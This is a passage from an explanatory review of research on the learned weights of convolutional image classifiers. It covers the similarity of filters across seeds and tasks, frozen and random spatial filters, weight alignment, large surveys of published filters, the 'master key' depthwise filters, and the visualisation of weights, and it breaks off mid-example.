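In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four networks on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, changing only the random seed. The networks had nearly the same architecture as AlexNet, and their accuracies were between 58.65% and 58.84%. Li and colleagues recorded every channel's activations over the validation images. For each channel in one network, they then looked for the channel in another network whose activations correlated with it most strongly.

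| Convolutional layer | Channels | Channels with no counterpart above a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% |
| 2 | 256 | 37% |
| 3 | 384 | 63% |
| 4 | 384 | 92% |
| 5 | 256 | 75% |

First-layer filters can be displayed as images, so the first row is the most relevant to interpreting pictures of weights. About 16 of the 96 filters in one network had no close counterpart in the other, although both networks were trained on the same task and data and reached almost the same accuracy.

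These correlations compare activations and not weights. Leaving aside the nonlinear function, two first-layer units with weights w and v have the correlation

wᵀΣv / √((wᵀΣw)(vᵀΣv)),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the image patches. Photographs contain little fine speckle, so Σ gives speckle very little weight, and two filters whose pictures differ only in speckle count as a near-perfect match.

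A network may represent a feature even if it has no counterpart for a particular channel in another network. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might represent faces with six units and another with five, which would leave the sixth unit without a partner. To allow for this, they predicted each channel in one network from a weighted sum of channels in the other, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. On average, 4.7 channels were enough in the first layer and 2.5 in the second.

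So the networks often learned different patterns that span the same subspace (the set of all weighted sums of those patterns), like the edges and diagonals in the linear example above.

The prediction worked poorly in the third, fourth and fifth layers, even without a penalty. Li and colleagues did not fully understand why. The networks may have learned different features there, or the fitting may have failed. In their table, nine out of ten channels in the fourth layer lack a good match even between networks trained on the same task. A comparison between tasks has to account for this mismatch before attributing any difference to the task.

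### The spatial filters look alike everywhere

*On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (Guth and Ménard, 2024) directly compares the weights of networks trained with different datasets, labels and seeds. The networks are slightly simplified versions of VGG-11, an image classifier with eight convolutional layers. Each pair of incoming and outgoing channels has its own grid of weights, so a layer with 64 incoming and 128 outgoing channels has 8,192 grids, too many to compare by eye.

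They summarised the k by k grids in each layer with a covariance matrix. Its entry for positions p and q is the average, over all pairs of channels, of the weight at p times the weight at q. Each eigenvector of this matrix is a pattern on the grid, so it can be drawn. The first is the direction in which the filters vary most, the second is the direction of greatest remaining variation, and so on. The eigenvalues give the amount of variation along each direction.

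On ImageNet, every layer except the first had nearly the same leading eigenvectors. The patterns widened slightly with depth, and adjacent eigenvectors sometimes swapped ranks because their eigenvalues were close. Outside the first layer, the patterns were also recognisably the same for filters of 3 by 3, 5 by 5 and 7 by 7 weights, and for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes, and on ImageNet shrunk to the same size of 32 by 32 pixels.

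Part of this agreement follows from the mathematics of smooth filters. The table shows two examples of a filter with three weights in a row, each with a variance of 1, where neighbouring weights vary together more than distant ones.

| Covariance between neighbours, and between the two ends | First eigenvector (eigenvalue) | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.2 | 0.53, 0.66, 0.53 (1.95) | 0.71, 0, −0.71 (0.80) | 0.47, −0.75, 0.47 (0.25) |
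| 0.4 and 0.1 | 0.52, 0.68, 0.52 (1.62) | 0.71, 0, −0.71 (0.90) | 0.48, −0.74, 0.48 (0.48) |

The covariances differ considerably, but both have eigenvectors that look like a blob, an edge and a bar. Left-right symmetry alone forces the edge pattern to be an eigenvector. The two cases differ almost entirely in their eigenvalues, and Guth and Ménard found that layers also differ mostly in their eigenvalues. Independent random weights would have no preferred patterns, so the eigenvectors show that training made the filters smooth, but they are a poor way to tell which task a network was trained on. A comparison of two tasks is therefore more informative if it shows the eigenvalues beside the eigenvectors.

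Guth and Ménard trained a network on ImageNet with random labels, so it could only memorise which label went with which photograph. Its filters still developed slightly distorted versions of the patterns found in a network that had learned to recognise objects.

### What random labels do to the first layer

*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2020) had already explained this effect for the first layer. The paper proved that the covariance matrix of the trained first-layer weights has the same eigenvectors as the covariance matrix of the inputs when the inputs follow a normal distribution with mean zero, the starting weights favour no direction, and the labels are random.

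The proof relies on symmetry, which can be shown in two dimensions. With axes along the eigenvectors of the input covariance, the coordinates x₁ and x₂ are independent. Reversing the sign of x₁ in every training example therefore gives a training set that was exactly as likely as the original. Because the labels are random, the reversal breaks no connection between inputs and labels. If the sign of each unit's first starting weight is also reversed, every weighted sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ stays the same, so training runs exactly as before and ends with w₁ reversed. The final weights (w₁, w₂) and (−w₁, w₂) are therefore equally likely. Their products w₁w₂ and −w₁w₂ cancel on average, so the weights have no covariance between the two axes, and their covariance has the same eigenvectors as that of the inputs.

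The argument fails for real labels, because a reversed input may belong to another class. Yet Maennel and colleagues measured nearly the same agreement on CIFAR-10 with real labels as with random ones. They suggest that a patch of 3 by 3 pixels contains almost no information about what the photograph shows, so even real labels are close to random relative to the patches a first-layer filter receives.

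The proof determines the eigenvectors but not the eigenvalues. In the experiments, the weights were generally larger in directions in which the images varied more, but became smaller again beyond a certain amount of variation. The curve relating weight size to image variation had a similar shape for real and random labels.

A single first-layer filter can look like noise even when the layer as a whole closely follows the statistics of the images. Maennel and colleagues trained 70 networks with 64 first-layer filters each and needed all of them to estimate the covariance of the weights. Its leading eigenvectors visibly resembled those of the image patch covariance, but the match was not obvious in a random selection of the filters.

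Networks first trained on random labels usually learned a new set of images faster, even after Maennel and colleagues scaled the weights back to their original size. In a small network with one convolutional layer, they replaced the trained filters with random ones drawn from a normal distribution with the same covariance, which preserved almost all of the gain in speed. The gain in this network therefore came almost entirely from the filters' covariance, which the images largely determine.

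In some settings, though, many units in later layers had become so specialised that they stopped responding when the training images changed, which slowed learning on the new task. The problem was smaller in wider networks.

### Networks with frozen spatial filters

If the spatial filters depend so little on the task, a network might not need to learn them. This is hard to test with an ordinary convolutional layer because it combines positions and channels in one step. A separable layer uses two steps. First, a depthwise convolution slides a filter, which can be displayed as a small image, across each incoming channel separately. Then a pointwise convolution computes weighted sums of the resulting channels at each position, without combining positions.

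Cazenavette, Julin and Lucey (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing*, trained either the channel mixing or the spatial filters of such networks and left the other at its random starting values. (Guth and Ménard drew on a version from 2022.) Networks that learned only channel mixing performed almost as well as fully trained ones on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the gap closed as the networks became wider. Networks that learned only spatial filters did far worse. Cazenavette and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, because channel mixing has many more weights. For example, in a layer with 3 by 3 filters and 128 outgoing channels, each depthwise filter has 9 weights, and 128 pointwise weights connect its output to the outgoing channels.

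The result held for ConvMixer, an architecture whose 8-by-8 filters are large enough to interpret. The trained filters had clear structure and differed from layer to layer, but networks with random speckle in their place were nearly as accurate. The result also held for a task that seems to depend entirely on position. The researchers scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way and trained networks to restore the original. Networks with random spatial filters did this almost as well as fully trained ones.

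Using the same nine random frozen filters on every channel lowered accuracy considerably, and frozen box filters, whose weights are all equal, lowered it further. Frozen identity filters, which pass each channel on unchanged, failed badly because the network then cannot combine neighbouring positions.

Simple algebra explains much of the success of random filters. Suppose that a channel passes through two random filters with two positions each, (2, 1) and (1, 1). Channel mixing can weight their outputs by −2 and 3, and

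−2 × (2, 1) + 3 × (1, 1) = (−1, 1).

The network now has an edge detector, although neither frozen filter looks like one. In the same way, nine independent 3 by 3 filters on one channel can be combined into any 3 by 3 filter if no nonlinear function comes between the two steps. The separable networks that Cazenavette and colleagues derived from ResNet, a standard image classifier, had nine filters per channel, so part of what they count as channel mixing is actually spatial filtering. *The Power of Linear Combinations* (2023) gives this as the central explanation and reports that networks with random frozen filters can even outperform fully trained ones when there are enough such combinations. This can't be the whole explanation, because nine shared random filters could also be combined into any 3 by 3 filter, yet they did much worse.

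Guth and Ménard also froze their spatial filters, but used the common eigenvectors instead of random values. Each input channel passes through ten fixed filters (the first five eigenvectors and their negatives), then ReLU, normalisation and a learned pointwise layer. This network recovered most of the original network's performance. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, the pointwise layer can again form new filters, this time by combining five smooth patterns.

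Pictures of the spatial filters are identical for all networks built this way, whatever their task, so any effect of the dataset or the labels must be in the pointwise weights.

### Aligning two networks

Channel 7 need not respond to the same thing in two networks, so Guth and Ménard align the networks before comparing their pointwise weights. Let φ(x) be the list of hidden responses to an image x in the first network, and φ′(x) the list in the second. They look for the matrix A that minimises

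E‖Aφ(x) − φ′(x)‖²,

where E stands for the average over images. A has to be orthogonal, which means that it can rotate or reflect the responses but not stretch them.

A is restricted to orthogonal matrices because networks trained from different seeds often give nearly the same similarities between images. If φ(x)·φ(y) and φ′(x)·φ′(y) agree for every pair of images, the two sets of responses can differ only by a rotation or reflection. Finding the best A is called the Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution.

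Once A is known, it can be applied to the weights of the next layer. A unit with weights w′ in the second network receives

w′·φ′(x) ≈ w′·Aφ(x) = (Aᵀw′)·φ(x).

This equals w·φ(x) for every image if w = Aᵀw′, or equivalently w′ = Aw. The weights to compare are therefore w′ and Aw, not w′ and w.

An example with two hidden channels shows how much this matters. Responses can be negative here because the normalisation step subtracts each channel's average.

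| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden responses to image 1 | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Hidden responses to image 2 | (0, 1) | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| Weights of a unit in the next layer | (2, 1) | (0.4, 2.2) |
| The unit's total for image 1 | 2 | 0.24 + 1.76 = 2 |
| The unit's total for image 2 | 1 | −0.32 + 1.32 = 1 |

The two units compute the same thing. Drawn side by side, their weights suggest that the first relies mainly on channel 1 and the second almost entirely on channel 2, and the cosine similarity between the two lists is only 0.6. The matrix that turns the first network's responses into the second's is

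A = (0.6, −0.8; 0.8, 0.6),

with the rows separated by a semicolon. Applying it to the first unit's weights gives

Aw = (0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1, 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1) = (0.4, 2.2),

which is exactly w′. After alignment the cosine similarity is 1.

Alignment can also make networks look more alike than they are. Braun and colleagues found that arbitrary linear mixing could match networks with different functions. Guth and Ménard's method is less prone to this because it allows only rotations, and because they fit A to the responses and then test it on weights that weren't used in the fit. It is still more permissive than matching single units, since rotating a ReLU network generally changes what it computes.

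### Comparing channel mixing across tasks

Guth and Ménard compute the covariance matrix of the aligned weights in each layer and compare its leading eigenvectors, rather than pairing up individual units. They used the same method for the spatial filters, but here each eigenvector is a list of numbers for hidden channels and cannot be drawn as a shape.

They first remove the part of the covariance that could be due to chance. The networks were trained without weight decay, so their random starting weights are still present in the final ones. If those starting weights have variance 1 and the layer has γ incoming channels for each outgoing one, chance alone produces eigenvalues up to about (1 + √γ)². Guth and Ménard set eigenvalues below this limit to zero and shrink those above it. With equal numbers of incoming and outgoing channels, for example, the limit is 4 and an eigenvalue of 9 becomes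 about 6.85.

The similarity of two covariance matrices C₁ and C₂ is then

cos θ = ‖C₁^½ C₂^½‖₁ / √(tr C₁ × tr C₂).

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's eigenvalues, and ‖ ‖₁ is the sum of its singular values. If the matrices share their eigenvectors and have eigenvalues λᵢ and μᵢ, the numerator is the sum of √(λᵢμᵢ). For example, if the eigenvalues are 4 and 1 in one network and 1 and 4 in the other, the similarity is (2 + 2)/5 = 0.8. Guth and Ménard rescale the similarity so that it is 0 between a matrix and a randomly rotated copy of it, and 1 between a matrix and a second estimate of it from a fresh random sample.

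All of these comparisons used images of 32 by 32 pixels.

| What differs between the two networks | Similarity of their channel mixing |
|---|---|
| Only the seed | High, the most that any other comparison could reach |
| The natural-image dataset | High over a range of layers, fading with depth |
| The set of random labels | High up to layer 5 |
| True labels in one, random labels in the other | About 0.2 |

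The datasets included CIFAR-100, five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and two non-overlapping sets of 100 ImageNet classes. The early layers of these networks mixed their channels in much the same way. Datasets with more classes or more variety produced more eigenvectors above the chance level, so the number of these eigenvectors may be more informative about a dataset than their directions. The similarity gradually disappeared in the deepest layers, which is consistent with the final layers having to separate different sets of classes.

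A network trained on true labels and one trained on random labels had similar spatial eigenvectors, but their channel mixing had little in common. Two networks that memorised different sets of random labels mixed their channels similarly, so random labels seem to lead to a consistent solution of their own, not just the disorder one would expect from memorisation.

Networks with random labels were trained for 360 passes through the data, compared with 90 for those with true labels, because memorising takes longer. Some of the difference between them could come from the extra training. Training a network on true labels for 360 passes would show how much. Extra training cannot explain the agreement between networks trained on two different sets of random labels, since both were trained for the same time.

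The results are discouraging for interpreting networks through pictures of their weights. The spatial filters are the part of a convolutional network that is easy to show as a picture, but they contain little information about the task. Much of the difference between tasks is in channel mixing, which has no natural picture. One could draw the spatial filter that the pointwise weights form for each pair of channels, but this would produce thousands of drawings.

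Guth and Ménard presented this work at a conference workshop. It covers only one family of architectures and only classification tasks, and its analysis of channel mixing is limited to very small images. They also do not determine what any of the channel eigenvectors represents.

### Tests since 2025

Newer experiments have extended the findings on spatial filters to larger images and other architectures. In 2025, Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues studied ConvNeXt, a modern classifier built from depthwise filters and pointwise layers, in *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*. They trained one network on ImageNet's man-made objects, copied its depthwise filters into a new network, froze them, and trained the remaining weights on natural objects. The new network reached 86.9% accuracy, the same as a network that had learned its own filters. Shuffling the transferred filters across layers lowered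 accuracy only to 86.2%.

This contradicts a well-known 2014 experiment in which Yosinski and colleagues split ImageNet in the same way and found that accuracy fell further as they transferred deeper layers. Their network had ordinary convolutional layers, so they transferred the channel mixing together with the spatial filters. That may explain part of the contrast but not all of it, because a large ResNet also has ordinary convolutional layers, and it kept 92.5% of its original accuracy when Babaiee and colleagues transferred all of them. Smaller ResNets lost much more accuracy.

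They also moved depthwise filters between six datasets. A network for recognising cat and dog breeds reached 52.4% with frozen filters from an earlier network trained on the same pet photographs, and about 62% with filters from a network trained on photographs of food. Larger source datasets generally gave better filters, so the quality of the filters reflected the amount and variety of the data more than its subject.

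Successful transfer does not prove that different tasks produce the same filters. Random filters also work when the rest of the network can adapt to them, so a transfer experiment with retraining would probably succeed with many kinds of filter. A later paper from the same group, *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs* (2025), by Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues, includes a stricter test without retraining. The researchers searched for a small set of patterns to replace all the filters of a trained network. They replaced each filter with af + b, where f is the closest pattern in the set and a and b are two fitted numbers.

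| Network | Depthwise filters | Original accuracy | With eight selected patterns | With eight random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | 6,624 | 83.0% | 76.7% | 0.10% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Huge | 49,632 | 86.3% | 82.8% | 0.09% |
| HorNet Small | 17,232 | 83.5% | 78.1% | 1.0% |

The eight patterns came from a search on the first network alone, but they also worked in HorNet, which has a different architecture. This is good evidence that the trained filters lie close to a few shapes. The collapse with random patterns doesn't contradict the earlier results, because the channel mixing could not adapt in that test. When Babaiee and colleagues trained ConvNeXt V2 Tiny from scratch with the eight patterns frozen, it reached 82.7% accuracy, slightly above the 82.5% for the ordinary network without extra pretraining.

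The eight patterns resemble standard image-processing filters, such as small blurs, edge detectors and a bright centre with a dark surround. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) describes them as differences between neighbouring positions applied to a slightly blurred image, and finds that filters calculated from this description work well in place of the learned ones. Because these filters can be calculated without looking at any dataset, they are of little help in identifying which dataset a network was trained on.

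There is much less new evidence about channel mixing. Babaiee and colleagues also froze and transferred pointwise layers, but accuracy fell sharply even when the layers came from a network trained on the same dataset, from 87.6% to 63.6% for food photographs. They attribute the drop to the difficulty of training new filters around fixed pointwise layers, and caution that it does not show that pointwise layers are task-specific. The claim that channel mixing separates true from random labels therefore still depends mainly on Guth and Ménard's small VGG networks.

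*The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (2025) reports that a few shared directions capture much of the information in the weights of more than 1,200 models, regardless of their task or starting weights. The models include 500 image-classifying transformers and 500 adapters for the language model Mistral-7B. An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained on top of a fixed model. All 500 adapters share the same base model, so they have the same hidden channels in the same order and need no alignment. This also makes their agreement less surprising than agreement between networks with independent random starts.

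## Surveys of filters from hundreds of published models

Controlled comparisons change one condition at a time, but each covers only a few tasks and architectures. Published models vary far more. For *CNN Filter DB*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2022) collected 647 convolutional networks for jobs as different as outlining the brain in medical scans and turning photographs into Monet-style paintings. They extracted all 1,464,797,156 of the networks' 3 by 3 filters. The networks cover 11 tasks and 71 training datasets. Gavrikov and Keuper sorted the datasets by hand into 16 types of image, such as natural scenes, handwriting and medical scans.

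Most of the networks came from public collections. Gavrikov and Keuper trained the rest on small datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10, using architectures much larger than those tasks need.

A collection like this shows how much the filters of real models vary, but it gives much weaker evidence of why, because networks trained for different tasks usually also differ in architecture, preprocessing and length of training. The collection is also unbalanced, since 355 of its 647 networks are ImageNet classifiers.

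### Comparing populations of filters

Nobody can look at over a billion pictures, so Gavrikov and Keuper compared distributions. They first divided each filter by its largest absolute weight, which removes differences in contrast. A row of weights (0.02, 0, −0.01) and a row (2, 0, −1) both become (1, 0, −0.5). They then subtracted the average filter and computed the principal components, which are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, as in Guth and Ménard's pictures. A filter with nine weights has nine components, and

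f = f̄ + c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c₉v₉,

where f̄ is the average filter, vᵢ is a component and cᵢ is the amount of it in the filter f.

For any group of filters, such as all those from segmentation networks, they made a histogram of each coefficient with 70 bins. If Pₓ and Qₓ are the shares of two groups' filters in bin x, the symmetric Kullback-Leibler divergence is

K = Σ (Pₓ − Qₓ) log(Pₓ/Qₓ).

It is zero when the histograms match and grows as they separate. With only two bins, a group split 50:50 and a group split 60:40 have K = 0.0182 + 0.0223 = 0.0405, using natural logarithms. The shift between the groups is a weighted average over the components,

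D = a₁K₁ + a₂K₂ + … + a₉K₉,

where aᵢ is the share of the filters' total variance along component i.

If two groups' coefficients follow bell curves with the same centre, and one curve is r times as wide as the other, then K = ½(r² + 1/r²) − 1. For a sense of scale, a 10% difference in width gives K = 0.018, and a twofold difference gives K = 1.125.

D ignores where filters are in a network. Shuffling all the filters would stop the network from working, but D between the original and the shuffled version would be zero. D also compares each component separately, so it can miss differences in how components combine. Suppose two components are a vertical and a horizontal edge. In one network, half the filters have coefficients (1, 1) and half have (−1, −1). In another, half have (1, −1) and half have (−1, 1). The two networks contain edges along opposite diagonals, but the histograms for each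 component are identical, so D is again zero.

The most serious omission is channel mixing. Scaling every filter to the same maximum discards how strongly each incoming channel contributes, and pooling the filters discards which channels they connect. In Guth and Ménard's controlled comparison, networks trained on true and random labels differed mainly in channel mixing, so two networks can have a small D and still have learned very different things.

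### How much the task matters

Gavrikov and Keuper retrained several architectures on CIFAR-10 to see how much the seed alone changes the filters. For ResNet-9, D between runs stayed below 0.00053, which would correspond to bell curves that differ in width by under 2%. For MobileNetV2, it stayed below 0.026, or about 12%. A shift of 0.01 would therefore be far above the noise for ResNet-9 but within it for MobileNetV2.

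They suspect that training can settle into more distinct solutions with MobileNetV2, but chance could explain much of the gap. Two random samples of n filters from the same distribution have an expected K of roughly 2 × 69/n when all 70 bins are well filled. The CIFAR-10 version of MobileNetV2 has only 7,232 filters of this size, so its expected K is roughly 0.019. ResNet-9 uses ordinary convolutional layers, and just one of them can have more filters than that, so its histograms are much less noisy.

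Over all pairs of models in the collection, the average divergence along the first component was 0.90, far above either baseline. But those pairs can differ in architecture, task and training data all at once. When Gavrikov and Keuper compared only ResNet classifiers, the shifts were negligible whatever the training data, except in a few networks with many empty filters.

Grouping the filters by task also showed small shifts between most pairs of tasks. Classification, segmentation, object detection and image generation all had similar distributions. Some of this similarity is expected because networks for other tasks typically contain a classifier as their first stage. If a developer copied that stage from a published ImageNet model, its filters were first trained for classification.

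The clearest exception was the discriminator of a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains a generator to produce images and a discriminator to tell them from real ones. The discriminators' coefficients roughly followed bell curves of similar width along every component, as random starting weights would. Gavrikov and Keuper interpret this as a sign of a "confused" discriminator, which can no longer tell real images from generated ones once training has succeeded. They may be right, but a discriminator could also work with nearly random spatial filters, as Cazenavette and colleagues' classifiers did.

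Among image types, networks trained on medical scans differed most from the others. Their histograms had narrow spikes, which suggests that many filters were nearly identical, and an extremely large share of the filters in the last 80% of the networks' depth was close to zero. Networks trained on computer-generated fractals also differed, but less. Their coefficients varied unusually widely along the first component, yet they had fewer empty or repeated filters than average, so this difference is more likely to reflect a real effect of the images on filter shape.

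Several other groups are too small or too uniform to interpret. The plant and texture groups each contain only one model, and the texture model is a GAN discriminator. All the handwriting models are deliberately oversized, so any pattern in their filters could come from the networks' size just as well as from the handwriting data.

The conclusion about tasks also changed as the collection grew. In *An Empirical Investigation of Model-to-Model Distribution Shifts in Trained Convolutional Filters*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2022) used the same measure on 391 models and concluded that shifts between tasks were relatively high, even for related architectures and the same data. Super-resolution (sharpening low-resolution images) was a strong outlier, but it was represented by only one model. With 647 models, they concluded that shifts were mostly independent of the task. The larger collection deserves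 more weight, but the result is not firm because it depends so much on which models are available.

### Empty and repeated filters

Gavrikov and Keuper use the word degeneration for layers whose filters are mostly empty, repetitive or random. They measure emptiness by sparsity, the share of a layer's filters in which all nine weights are close to zero. For the other two they use the entropy

H = −(a₁ log₁₀ a₁ + … + a₉ log₁₀ a₉),

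where the aᵢ are now the shares of variance within a single layer. If all the variance lies along one component, H is 0, and the filters differ only in how much of one pattern they contain. If it is spread evenly over all nine, H reaches its maximum of log₁₀ 9, or 0.954.

Average entropy fell from 0.75 in early layers to 0.5 in late ones. An entropy of H is equivalent to 10^H equally important components, so the equivalent number of components fell from about 5.6 to 3.2.

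A very high entropy suggests that a layer has had little or no training. To set a threshold, Gavrikov and Keuper generated random filters and recorded the lowest entropy for each size of layer. By their fitted formula, a layer of 64 filters counts as random if its entropy is above 0.90, and a layer of about a thousand filters if it is above 0.95. They found no comparable rule for when entropy is too low or sparsity too high. Sparsity averaged 12%, but it varied widely. More than half of all layers had almost no empty filters, while in about a tenth of layers more than half the filters were empty.

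CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 show how these signs can be mistaken for effects of the task. Both datasets have 60,000 photographs, so CIFAR-100 has fewer examples of each class. Gavrikov and Keuper trained the same architectures on both datasets with the same settings. Most of the networks were larger than necessary. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 reached 94.8% accuracy, while ResNet-152, which has many more layers, reached only 93.5%. Both sets of networks had more empty filters than ImageNet classifiers did, especially in deep layers. The networks trained on CIFAR-10 had the most, and their entropy also fell faster with depth, approaching zero in the deepest layers.

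Weight pictures from the CIFAR-10 networks would contain more grey squares and more near-duplicates than those from the other set. The dataset caused this difference, but the pictures would show how much of the network the task needed and nothing about the vehicles and animals in CIFAR-10. A larger network trained on CIFAR-100 would probably look much the same. Gavrikov and Keuper presume that regularisation empties the surplus filters, which fits the way weight decay shrinks any weight that the training data do not maintain. If so, the strength of weight decay and the length of training should also affect the number of grey squares.

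Changing the training method can also remove the signs. Some ImageNet classifiers in the collection had undergone robust training, which teaches a network to withstand small input changes designed to mislead it. These classifiers had almost no empty filters in their deep layers and higher entropy throughout, although they had the same dataset and task as ordinary classifiers.

Gavrikov and Keuper attribute most of the shift between groups to degeneration, but how much it contributes remains unclear. When they removed every layer that looked random, or that had both low entropy and many empty filters, they found no clear correlation between a group's share of degenerate layers and its average shift. They blame the lack of well-founded thresholds for this. Their explanation of the medical models is therefore plausible but untested. A direct test would be to train one architecture on medical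 scans and on photographs, at several widths, and check whether the difference disappears once neither network has surplus filters.

### Early and late layers

Networks trained on natural images commonly learn two kinds of first-layer filter: blobs of colour, and Gabor filters, which are patches of stripes that fade towards the edges. These seem to appear whatever the dataset or task, so in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) described them as general. They reasoned that features must become specific by the last layer, which gives scores for particular classes.

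They looked for the point of change with the transfer experiment that Babaiee and colleagues later repeated. When they copied and froze layers between networks trained on man-made and natural objects, accuracy fell mainly if they included layers beyond the third. Many researchers concluded that only early layers can be reused for new tasks.

Gavrikov and Keuper's survey found instead that classifiers varied most from one another in their first and last layers, and less in between. Object detectors varied only in the first tenth of their depth, and face detectors only in the first four tenths. Gavrikov and Keuper therefore question the usual advice to freeze the early layers of a classifier when adapting it to new data.

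Variation in filters between models is not evidence against reuse, because a frozen filter can be useful for a new task even if another network would have learned a different one. The survey also includes only 3 by 3 filters, which excludes the 11 by 11 filters in AlexNet's first layer, where stripes are easy to see. Most of the classifiers it compares were trained on the same task, ImageNet classification, so the variation in their early layers probably comes more from architecture and preprocessing than from what the networks had to recognise.

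Later transfer experiments cast doubt on the 2014 interpretation that early layers are general and late layers specific. Babaiee and colleagues reversed the procedure on ResNet-18, freezing layers from the end of the network backwards and training the earlier ones. Under the 2014 reasoning, their results would imply that the late layers are general and the early ones specific. Large ResNets also transfer better, which is hard to reconcile with the older view because one would expect deeper, more accurate networks to have more specialised late layers.

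Yosinski and colleagues had already noted that, besides specialisation, cutting a network in two can reduce accuracy because it separates layers that adapted to each other during training. This can happen whichever end is frozen. In ConvNeXt, where only the depthwise filters were transferred, the cut did not visibly reduce accuracy. When Babaiee and colleagues copied just the filters of the first three layers, repeated them through the rest of the network and froze them all, accuracy on natural objects still did not drop.

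### Blurs and differences

Depthwise filters suit a survey better than ordinary ones because they are separate from the channel mixing. In *Unveiling the Unseen*, Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024) examined millions of them from many models, using an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress each filter into a short code and rebuild the filter from it. In every layer the filters fell into a few clusters, which resembled Gaussians, differences of Gaussians and their derivatives. These clusters accounted for over 90% of the filters in ConvNeXt models and over 95% in ConvNeXt V2.

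A Gaussian filter is a blur whose weights fall off from the centre in a bell curve, roughly (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) for three positions in a row. Its derivative subtracts one side from the other, as in (−0.5, 0, 0.5), and so detects edges. A narrow Gaussian minus a wide one, such as (0, 1, 0) − (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) = (−0.25, 0.5, −0.25), responds to a bright spot on a darker background.

The architecture may explain some of the blur filters. *Efficient CNN Architecture Design Guided by Visualization* (2022) reports that in networks including MobileNet, ShuffleNet and EfficientNet, depthwise filters usually resemble Gaussians in the layers that shrink the image. Shrinking an image by discarding positions turns fine detail into false coarse patterns unless the image is blurred first, so a blur is useful in these layers whatever the network has to recognise.

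*We Need Far Fewer Unique Filters Than We Thought* (Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of using only eight frozen depthwise filters. A later paper by Babaiee and colleagues describes how they found these eight patterns, which they call "master key" filters. They trained an autoencoder to compress each 7 by 7 filter into one number between 0 and 1, then decoded 50 evenly spaced numbers from that range into candidate filters. They replaced ConvNeXt V2 Tiny's own filters with these candidates and repeatedly removed the candidate that mattered least to the network's performance. Accuracy stayed fairly stable until about ten were left and fell steeply below eight. A second search, among close variants of the best ten, produced the final eight.

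The choice of patterns mattered more than their number, since the eight selected patterns did better than 50 evenly spaced candidates. The network kept an accuracy of 75.4% with the 50 candidates, 66.9% with 25, and 1.0% with ten.

*Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, from September 2025, describes these patterns with formulas from scale-space theory, a mathematical account of how to analyse images at different levels of blur. The researchers matched each of the 6,624 depthwise filters in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny to the closest formula, and nearly two thirds were closest to a blur.

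| Type of pattern | Patterns of this type | Filters matched to it |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | 1 | 4,176 |
| Sharpening, which makes the centre stand out | 1 | 915 |
| Difference between opposite sides of the centre | 2 | 859 |
| Difference between the centre and one neighbour | 4 | 674 |

They tested the formulas by swapping them into a trained network without changing anything else, and by freezing them while the rest of the network trained.

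| Depthwise filters in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | Accuracy, other weights unchanged | Accuracy after training the other weights |
|---|---|---|
| The network's own | 83.0% | 82.79% |
| Eight learned patterns | 76.7% | 82.70% |
| Eight formulas | 65.70% | 82.54% |

The middle column is the better measure of how closely the formulas match the trained filters. The formulas capture much of the filters' structure, but using them lowers accuracy by 11 percentage points compared with the learned patterns. After training, that gap shrinks to 0.15 points because the other weights adapt to the filters. Letting training adjust the width of each blur raised accuracy only to 82.61%.

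The researchers chose the formula for each channel of the frozen-formula network by examining a network already trained on ImageNet, and they started the other weights from a pretrained model, so the network benefited from earlier ImageNet training. Which channel gets which formula may not matter much, since ConvNeXt still performed well with shuffled filters in the earlier transfer experiment.

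## Weights between hidden layers of large networks

Counting millions of filters shows which shapes are common, but not which channels the filters connect. A network uses those connections to build, for example, a car detector from edges and blurs, so explaining how a large network does its task requires tracing the connections. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues argued that studying the connections between neurons can reveal meaningful algorithms in a network's weights. Much of the work that followed examined InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014.

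In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss and colleagues describe three obstacles to interpreting these weights. A weight from channel 12 to channel 87 means little to someone who doesn't know what either channel responds to. Many units influence each other only through units in between, so no single weight records the connection. There are also far too many weights to look at. A layer with 256 input channels and 512 output channels, for example, has 131,072 small grids of weights.

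### Labelling the ends of a weight

Voss and colleagues label each channel with its feature visualisation, the image optimised to excite it. A contextualised weight diagram shows the images for an incoming and an outgoing channel, along with the small grid of weights that connects them. To limit the number of diagrams, they start from one outgoing channel and draw only the incoming channels with the largest weights. They compare interpreting a network to reverse-engineering a program, with the labels corresponding to variable names.

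Feature visualisation can also be applied to the weights themselves. For each position in a filter, the method optimises an image to match the list of weights on all the incoming channels. For a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cars, the resulting images show windows in the upper positions and wheels in the lower ones. These images show much more about the task than the blurs and edges in the surveys, because such weights would be of little use to a network that never had to recognise vehicles. But one image per position can't represent a position that responds to several very different things.

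*Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* objects that these labels only move the problem from weights to features, because feature visualisations can be hard to interpret too. The optimised images often look unrealistic, especially for brain scans.

An optimised image can also be a wrong label. Suppose that a channel computes

ReLU(u) + 10 ReLU(v − 1),

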